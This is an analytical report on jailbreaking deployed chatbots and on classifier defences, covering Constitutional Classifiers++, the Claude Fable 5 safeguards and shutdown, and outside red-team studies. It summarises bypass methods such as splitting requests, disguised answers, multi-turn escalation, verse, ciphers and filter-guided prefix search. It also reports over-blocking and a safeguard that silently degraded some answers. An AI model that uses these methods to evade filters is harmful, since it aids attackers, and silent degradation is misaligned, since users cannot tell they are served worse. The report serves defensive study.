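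Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with two weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Some attacks scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, where the input filter missed them, and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous ingredients food flavourings. The output filter missed the disguise because it had no access to the prompt that explained it.

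Attackers who use these disguises get less accurate answers from the model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The first remedy was an "exchange" filter, which scores the answer together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but increased the filters' computing use by half. The next design used two filters in sequence. The first needed little computing, so it checked everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a better filter, which made the decision. A false alarm from the first filter then uses only a little more computing and doesn't lead to a refusal, so developers can set its threshold low.

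The final design replaces the small filter with a probe, which uses the activations that the chatbot already produces as it writes. The probe computes a weighted sum of those activations and converts it into a probability, a method close in principle to the search for a refusal direction inside a model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe takes about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

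A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words, so if training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the positions the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe did nearly as well as the better separate filter on a stored set of jailbreaks, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two also made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which blocks or allows it based on the combined score.

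The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each design. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a technique that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Filter computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
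| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange filters in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new filters add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the earlier filters. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That drop is less impressive given that Anthropic's own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% when run on real traffic.

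The final system is probably more robust than the 2025 design, but the number of vulnerabilities found can't show by how much. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their techniques got detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the final system had been no better than the 2025 design, participants would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reward scheme and half of the questions had also changed.

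According to a footnote in the paper, the reward scheme produced no universal jailbreak for the system with two filters in sequence, but expert testers outside the scheme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a reward scheme produces no universal jailbreak, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists.

Faults in the surrounding software can also defeat a good filter. During the 2025 test, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

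### Repeated tries

An attacker whom the filter stops can try again. As an illustration, suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 50% at 69 tries and 63% at 100. An attacker could make that many in an afternoon.

Real tries are not independent, so assuming that they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. A filter will usually give the same prompt much the same score each time. If "99%" means that one technique in a hundred always works and the others never do, someone who picks a technique at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who changes the technique after each failure can learn from what the filter blocks, so later tries may be much more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The chance also depends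 on the question. In Sharma and colleagues' reward scheme, only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

Account bans change the calculation further. If the service closes an account after five blocked tries, each account has a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of at least one success, and the attacker needs about 14 accounts for an even chance. How much protection this gives depends mostly on how hard it is to open a new account. Bans also slow the attacker's learning, which may matter more than limiting the number of tries per account.

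But a strict rule would catch innocent people too. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests will trigger the filter five times on average, and a chemist or security engineer will probably reach five flags much sooner. A service would do better to treat repeated flags as a reason to investigate. Anthropic said it could do this in a real deployment, and could also update the filters when it found a weakness. It left them unchanged during the 2025 public test.

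### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic relied heavily on filters when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the unfiltered model produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants.

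Fable 5's cybersecurity filter follows the January 2026 design, in which a probe passes suspicious traffic to a separate classifier. Anthropic trained it on harmful exchanges about hacking, varied them to imitate the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and gave extra weight to long tasks that take the model many steps. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Businesses using the programming interface get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

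On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a fair amount of work by then. Before the release, an outside reward scheme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to a company statement in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

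Anthropic also gave the filter what it calls a safety margin, so it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that requests about computer security range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, and a filter can only roughly judge where each one falls. If the threshold were set exactly where danger begins, some dangerous requests would get through. Anthropic therefore sets it well towards the harmless end. A dangerous request then has to look very harmless to get through, and a jailbreak that fools the filter only slightly will unlock something inside the margin that was unlikely to do harm.

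After Fable 5's release, Anthropic published a list of how the filter should treat different kinds of work. The filter should block ransomware and other malware. It should also block writing exploits, breaking into networks to test them, and similar work that security professionals do every day, because it can't determine who has permission. Finding flaws that other available tools can already find is low-risk, and Anthropic would prefer to allow much of it, but a large fraction falls within the margin. Debugging and fixing simple or already known flaws are harmless, so any block there is probably a false alarm. The list covers only cybersecurity. The filter doesn't cover fraud, for example, or prompts that get Claude to reveal its system prompt, which Anthropic publishes anyway.

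Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model and acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Fewer than 5% of early sessions fell back to Opus 4.8, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That is still a lot if most of those users wanted nothing dangerous.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports an independent test in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. The lower score overstates the loss for users of Anthropic's apps, who would get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, but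 it shows how much legitimate science the filters blocked.

At first Fable 5 also had a safeguard that silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help building advanced language models. Critics objected that users couldn't tell when this was happening. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the model refused to review the software's code, the researchers asked it to fix the code instead.

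The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison, who had a script sending the model a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

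The government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic, which said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. But the concern is fairly easy to infer. Anthropic could offer this model to the public only because safeguards were supposed to stop people from using its hacking skills. Within days, a small change of wording got the model to do security work it had just refused. If the same change worked on harder problems, anyone with an account might be able to use abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations.

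Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request, thought there had been no bypass. In remarks that Willison collected, she argued that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". People who protect software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considered this work the most valuable thing a model can do for them.

Anthropic's own tests support her view of what the researchers had obtained. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The technique therefore gave an attacker nothing that weaker public models couldn't provide. These tests don't show whether the same wording would have led Fable 5 to find harder and more dangerous flaws, which seems the more important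 question. Anthropic said only that the reported technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier against the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers which still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's own list counts fixing simple flaws as harmless and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk, so the company probably made the model less useful to ordinary programmers to stop something it didn't consider dangerous. The 99% figure also applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

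According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that on 26 June the government let some US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

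### Whether anyone can guarantee a filter

The shutdown raised the question of whether a government can reasonably demand a model that nobody can jailbreak, and Anthropic says such a demand is unreasonable. On 12 June it said it suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", and by the end of the month it was calling full robustness "probably impossible". It expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, and argued that if regulators recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading company could release anything new. Axios, as quoted by Willison, reported that a jailbreak-proof model was one way to end the dispute but might be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude from Anthropic might be enough.

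Nobody has proved that a guarantee is impossible, and a filter that blocks everything would trivially provide one. The disagreement is about how much useful work a company should give up for a given reduction in risk. Moussouris's argument suggests that in computer security, a guarantee would block a great deal of useful work. The same explanation of a flaw helps both the person repairing it and the person attacking it, so a filter that reliably kept it from attackers would also have to keep it from defenders. The case for a near-guarantee is stronger for nerve agents, because fewer people have a legitimate need for the details.

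If the unfiltered model is dangerous enough, the fact that no filter is perfect is also an argument for a government to keep it from the public. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It objected that this order hadn't followed such a process and that the evidence was insufficient.

Anthropic relies on several layers of defence in place of a guarantee. It tries to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to keep other jailbreaks narrow, and it monitors use so that it can stop attacks quickly. It has also started drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Monitoring makes customers' data less confidential, because Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data from Fable for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic admits that this requirement has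 hurt its relations with customers.

Anthropic has since reduced some of the over-blocking. Far fewer harmless requests now trigger Fable 5's biology filter, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. For the later Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wide margin for cybersecurity but reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The filters were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

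## What tests of deployed chatbots have found

Most published figures on filters come from developers. In tests by outsiders, jailbreak success rates range from about 2% to almost 90%, even among leading models of the same generation. Part of this spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how the testers measure success.

### How testers measure success

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden test requests that a technique gets answered:

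attack success rate = requests answered ÷ requests sent

To calculate it, testers have to decide which requests to send, how many times to try each one and what counts as an answer.

Attack success rates can vary widely with the type of request. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models for the network company Cisco. Their attacks succeeded 61% of the time on requests in the "murder" category and 4% of the time on bomb threats. They also counted it as a failure if a model used profanity or revealed its system prompt, and attempts to extract the prompt succeeded 41% of the time. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a success in that category means little for Claude.

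Results also depend on which jailbreaks are used. According to GovConExec, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to 94% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 8% for American models. Conley and Chang tested 15 models, all American, and their single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. The Center's 8% figure is therefore specific to the models and prompts it chose.

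The number of tries also matters. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. Angell and colleagues had 20 open models each answer 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times. Another language model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). Most prompts got much the same score each time, but nearly one in five got both a 0 and a 1 across the ten answers. About a quarter had a gap of at least 0.75 between their lowest and highest scores.

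Angell and colleagues summarised the ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, in two ways:

- strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10
- success = the highest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Suppose a prompt gets nine refusals and one complete answer. Its strength (the average score) is 0.1 and its success (the maximum score) is 1. A tester who samples one answer has a 90% chance of recording a failure, but an attacker who retries a few times may well get the complete answer. The average is a better guide to the result of a single attempt, while the maximum better reflects what a patient attacker can get. Comparing one study's average with another's maximum therefore tells you very little.

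Finally, a test needs a way to judge the answers. The crudest judge is a program that looks for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts every other answer as a successful jailbreak, even if it is evasive or useless. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges overestimate success for this reason, and they used one that also scores how helpful the answer is. Even a good automated judge mostly assesses whether an answer looks useful, so an expert or a physical test is needed to check whether the instructions would work.

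### One message or several

Some attacks need only one message. In November 2025 Piercosma Bisconti, Matteo Prandi and colleagues in Italy published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, whose first version covers 25 models. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard test set and had a language model turn them into verse. The average success rate rose from about 8% in prose to about 43% in verse. A smaller set of poems they wrote themselves succeeded 62% of the time.

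Three language models judged whether each answer was unsafe, and people checked a sample of the verdicts. The comparison between prose and verse is the most useful part, because the requests were the same and putting them in verse more than quintupled the success rate. But an answer could count as unsafe without being accurate or detailed enough to help anyone, so the 43% success rate doesn't measure how often the chatbots gave usable instructions.

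Real attackers can also keep talking. Conley and Chang sent each of their 15 models 2,006 single prompts, then ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the whole group, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They used five main strategies, including role-play, reframing a request after a refusal, and gradual escalation, which GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* calls "Crescendo". (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress.)

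The table shows some of Conley and Chang's results.

| Model | Success with one message | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

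GPT-5.4 looked almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 to single-message jailbreaks, but multi-turn jailbreaks succeeded against it more than twice as often. The two Grok rows are the same model with reasoning off and on, and turning it on halved the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks. Someone using an app built on Grok might not know which setting the business had chosen.

Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, did better in the longer attacks. Conley and Chang don't explain why. One possible reason is that the two tests used different requests. The single-message test sorted them into types such as hate speech and specialised advice, and the multi-turn test into categories such as murder and bomb threats. If so, part of the gap between the columns comes from the requests and not the number of turns. I would therefore be wary of reading the table as a pure measure of persistence, though I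 think persistence explains at least some of the jump from 18% to 73%.

Conley and Chang's success rate is the share of attacks that worked, and their attacks came from 1,456 conversations with about 4.8 attacks in each. If one of five attacks in a conversation succeeds, the rate for that conversation is 20%, even though the attacker has got an answer. The share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be a good deal higher than the figures in the table. Most subject categories also had only about five attacks per model, so the study can't show which model is weakest on a particular subject, such as murder.

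Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that surround them in a finished product, so their results are better evidence about refusal training than about what a ChatGPT or Gemini user would encounter. They also chose many prompts because they expected them to succeed, so the rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI security products, but that is no reason to dismiss the numbers.

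In July 2026 Cisco's researchers tested chatbots with questions about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the restrictions. The headline gives success rates of up to 88%, but that figure probably isn't specific to biological weapons. It matches the 88.3% that Conley and Chang had reported in May for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, a rate that covers many kinds of harmful request.

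The July test supports the narrower claim that gradual escalation could still draw some information about biological weapons from all three chatbots. Textbooks also contain some, and the result doesn't establish that the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. There is some evidence that chatbots can give more dangerous answers than a textbook would. Constantin reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some responses "dangerously accurate". OpenAI had rated GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk. Safeguards on this subject also blocked legitimate users, as when Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

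### Four covert tests by the US government

GAO went further than most testers in checking whether the answers were any good. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, then the four most used chatbots. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

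All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged feasible for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The two in the bomb scenario suggested a specific target, date and time. The two in the grid scenario named specific substations, and one also suggested a season. Every chatbot at some point refused a request, removed text or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. GAO did not publish the techniques or say which chatbot gave which result.

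The fullest public account of the method is *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) by Markus Brinsa, a businessman who writes about chatbot failures. Brinsa reports that the investigators began with ready-made prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, building each message on the previous reply, and that worked. If Brinsa's account is right, it suggests that developers had dealt with the published wordings but not with the techniques behind them. A test that used only the ready-made prompts would have found no failures in any of the four chatbots.

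According to Brinsa, GAO limited each test to 24 working hours and counted it as a success if someone could probably act on a plan built from the chatbot's answers. To check this, investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry expert, visited suggested locations and checked whether they could buy the materials. They didn't build a device, and they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

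This is a much stronger check than an automated judge, but the sample is tiny. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each chatbot once. If a persistent attempt of this kind worked only half the time, four out of four would still succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The result makes a low success rate unlikely, but it can't distinguish 70% from 95% or rank the companies.

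It is also hard to say how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. All four tests used chatbots, so none directly measured how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. If GAO's estimate is right, saving a would-be attacker several weeks of work is a real harm, but a different one from teaching them something they could not otherwise have learned.

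The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI also reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and, by Brinsa's account, found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO tested ChatGPT once and succeeded. Both counts can be right, because a few bad answers may be enough for a plan, or many answers that each look acceptable may add up to one. For someone worried about an attack, the outcome of the whole conversation matters more.

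Enforcement also came late, after the investigators already had the plans. One company suspended their account after testing had ended, and two deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

### What a successful jailbreak yields

GAO's experts judged the chatbots' answers good enough to use, but for a while there was reason to hope that jailbreaks usually spoiled the answers they unlocked. A model that has to decode a cipher, stay in character and follow a page of odd instructions has less of its capacity left for the question itself. Researchers call the loss the "jailbreak tax":

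tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the jailbreak

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers to dangerous questions, because nobody wants to test whether instructions for a weapon work. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbroke them and marked the answers against a key. Some jailbreaks got the model to answer but cut its accuracy by as much as 92%. In Anthropic's own tests of disguised requests, one disguise also cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4's answers to science questions, by 56%.

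Newer models seem to lose much less of their capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, including people at the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Nineteen used ciphers to hide the request and the answer. The other nine used role-play, injected instructions or suffixes found by automated search.

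The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology and laboratory work. They asked a model each question plainly and then inside each jailbreak. To imitate an attacker who tunes a jailbreak to get the most out of it, they also tried ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to reason first or to eliminate wrong options, and kept each jailbreak's best score on each set.

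Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 in this mode did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that misreads a question is unlikely to answer it correctly. Wei and colleagues' Base64 test had already shown that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak because it can decode the disguised request. Greater ability therefore helps the attacker both by making the disguise usable and by preserving more of the answer's accuracy.

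The loss in accuracy also depended on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% on the questions that relied most on recall and 21.8% on those that needed the most reasoning. Jailbreaks that added more text reduced accuracy more. In a preliminary experiment on a task that required many steps and the use of tools, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. This loss may therefore still offer some protection against people who use jailbroken models for long projects, even if it offers little against someone who needs a few facts.

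The most worrying result comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in which a program searches for a string of text to put before the question, using the filter's responses to find strings that bring it closer to allowing the request. The string affects the filter but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can largely ignore the string. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers, between 92% and 100% of these attacks got past the filter, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. Strings that were more effective against the filter did not reduce accuracy any further.

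Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on 25 harmful biology prompts and accuracy on ordinary exam questions, so they didn't directly show accurate answers to the harmful prompts. They counted an exchange as evasion whenever the filter let it through, which could include some exchanges in which the model itself declined. The accuracy figures are also close to a best case for the attacker, because an attacker without an answer key can't tell which of ten ways of asking works best.

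Multiple-choice questions can also hide some of the damage, because a model can gain points by guessing, which doesn't help in the same way when it has to write a protocol. With four options, guessing gets 25% on average. If a jailbreak lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, the tax (the share of accuracy lost) is 25%, but the model has lost 20 of the 55 points it had scored above guessing, or 36%.

Still, the main conclusion looks sound, and it is easier to believe because it is inconvenient for Anthropic. Zhu and colleagues recommend that when developers argue that a model is safe to release, they should not count on jailbreaks to make its answers meaningfully worse.

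### Scoring severity

A success rate treats every answered request alike, whether the model swore or wrote a working exploit. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it had been working on with partner companies. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines scores on four axes:

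- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for work at the level of an expert, or work that greatly speeds experts up.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
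- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique. Without that option, a secret technique that unlocks expert-level attacks on a few targets might score lower than a public one that gives a beginner modest help with many.

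Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If a jailbreak gets a model to find it today, the gain is 0, because every scanner already detects it.

A jailbreak's severity score can fall without any repair, because a rival releases a model that will do the same work for anyone who asks. Scoring jailbreaks this way is a sensible measure of what each one adds, but if every developer does it, the help available to attackers can rise steadily while each company's scores stay low. Anthropic would presumably rate the technique in the Fable 5 dispute CJS-0, since it found that weaker public models could do the same work, whereas the government treated the technique as grounds for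 stopping access.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI companies founded, followed with its own severity scale in November 2026.

Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity. It leaves out fraud and biological weapons, and for biological weapons there is no equivalent of a public scanner to compare with. It also leaves out the harm a fix can do, such as the extra false alarms programmers got after Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 technique.

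The scoring also has no axis for harm to the privacy of a chatbot's users. Anthropic's filters do aim to block data theft by hacking, so a jailbreak that helped with such a theft could score highly. But the score would reflect the attacker's new abilities, not whose records they took or how sensitive those were. If someone got a connected assistant to forward a patient's medical letters to a stranger, the capability gain could be 0, because searching a mailbox and sending an email take no hacking expertise, and the scoring would stop there.

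## How long a jailbreak keeps working and how far it carries to other models

Each of these tests measured jailbreaks on particular models over a short period. Developers then retrain their models, adjust their filters and replace old models with new ones, so a success rate measured in spring may be wrong by autumn. But news stories often report that an old jailbreak "still works". This can mean that someone got an answer with the original text, unchanged, that they had to edit it a little first, for example by changing the setting of a story, or that they wrote a new prompt using the same technique.

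If the exact text of a jailbreak prompt still works, anyone who finds it on a forum can use it without any skill. It should also be the easiest kind to block, because a filter only has to look for the known wording. A general jailbreak technique takes more skill to apply but is much harder to stop, because the developer has to change how the model responds to prompts nobody has written yet.

### The exact text

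Early jailbreaks spread mainly by copying. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that Shen and colleagues analysed more than 1,400 shared prompts, which users passed around and improved on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Another 2024 survey with the same title adds that some of the prompts succeeded up to 99% of the time on ChatGPT and GPT-4. One effective prompt had been online for over 240 days. That figure shows only how long the text circulated, though people sometimes cite it as a measure of how long jailbreaks last. A post can stay online after its prompt has stopped working.

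In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software flaws, described a jailbreak called "Inception", in which the user continues the conversation inside a story within a story. According to its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), almost the same wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. A second technique, which starts by asking the chatbot how it should not reply, worked on all of them except Meta AI.

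CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own and said that various companies had altered their services to prevent them. The public record contains little evidence of these changes. Its only company statement is from DeepSeek, which called Inception a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's design, and promised to keep improving the model. CERT/CC reported receiving no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X.

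The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in December 2026 that Inception still worked on Claude (*Anthropic*, 2026). According to the article, a security researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak chatbots, two of which worked on Claude. He reported these two to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market debut, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts got through. He said that even a very basic blacklist should have caught them, and that Anthropic had not answered his reports.

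The researcher appears to be David Kuszmar. The Greek story links to a July 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that describes his work, according to AInauten's summary, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. CERT/CC credits him with reporting Inception and cites the Spectrum article in its record of an earlier jailbreak, "Time Bandit", *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*. A photograph in Matthews (2026), *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, shows Anthropic's executives at the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after the share offering, so the retest took place in mid-November, about 20 months after CERT/CC notified Anthropic.

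If Kuszmar is right, this is the strongest evidence that an exact text can keep working, because Anthropic had replaced Claude's underlying model several times in those 20 months. But the evidence is one researcher's account of his own technique. Because Inception takes several turns, it is also hard to say what counts as an exact repeat. The user can send the same opening message, but the model's replies will differ, and the user has to adapt the later messages to them.

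It is also unclear what "resolved" meant. Anthropic may have fixed the model it had at the time without checking whether the fix carried over to later ones. Or it may have decided that the answers weren't dangerous enough to justify more false alarms. The seven techniques drew out recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine as well as advice on enriching uranium, and developers guard some of these subjects much more closely than others.

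Other evidence suggests that the exact text of a jailbreak often stops working. According to Brinsa, the ready-made prompts in GAO's covert tests failed on all four chatbots. Developers can easily collect public prompts and train on them, and they have a reason to start with the best known, since journalists and testers will try those.

Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark LLMs* that a company can't update or erase a copy of a model that someone has downloaded to their laptop. A prompt that works on that copy will go on working for as long as the owner keeps the copy, apart from random variation between answers. A jailbreak for an open model therefore lasts as long as people keep using that model. That could be quite short if newer models are much better, but nobody has to switch.

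### Edited versions

Fire and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel also ran one of the few early retests. They tried leading chatbots with a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and many were still vulnerable. They then developed it into a broader attack that worked on nearly all the models they tested and got answers to almost any question.

Fire and colleagues say in their abstract that the "main idea" of their attack was seven months old, so the impressive results belong to a new version. The attack is often described instead as a seven-month-old jailbreak that still worked, as in Landymore, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*. Fire and colleagues don't name the models they tested or give success rates, so it is impossible to tell how much the original had weakened or how much their changes helped. The study is decent evidence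 that a developer who knows about a method may leave it unfixed for months, but weak evidence about how long any particular wording keeps working.

One reason for the delay may be that in 2025 often no one was responsible for fixing a jailbreak, whereas someone usually is for an ordinary software flaw. When Fire and colleagues reported the attack, several companies never answered, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. This has partly changed, since Anthropic and OpenAI now run reward schemes or automated attacks to find jailbreaks.

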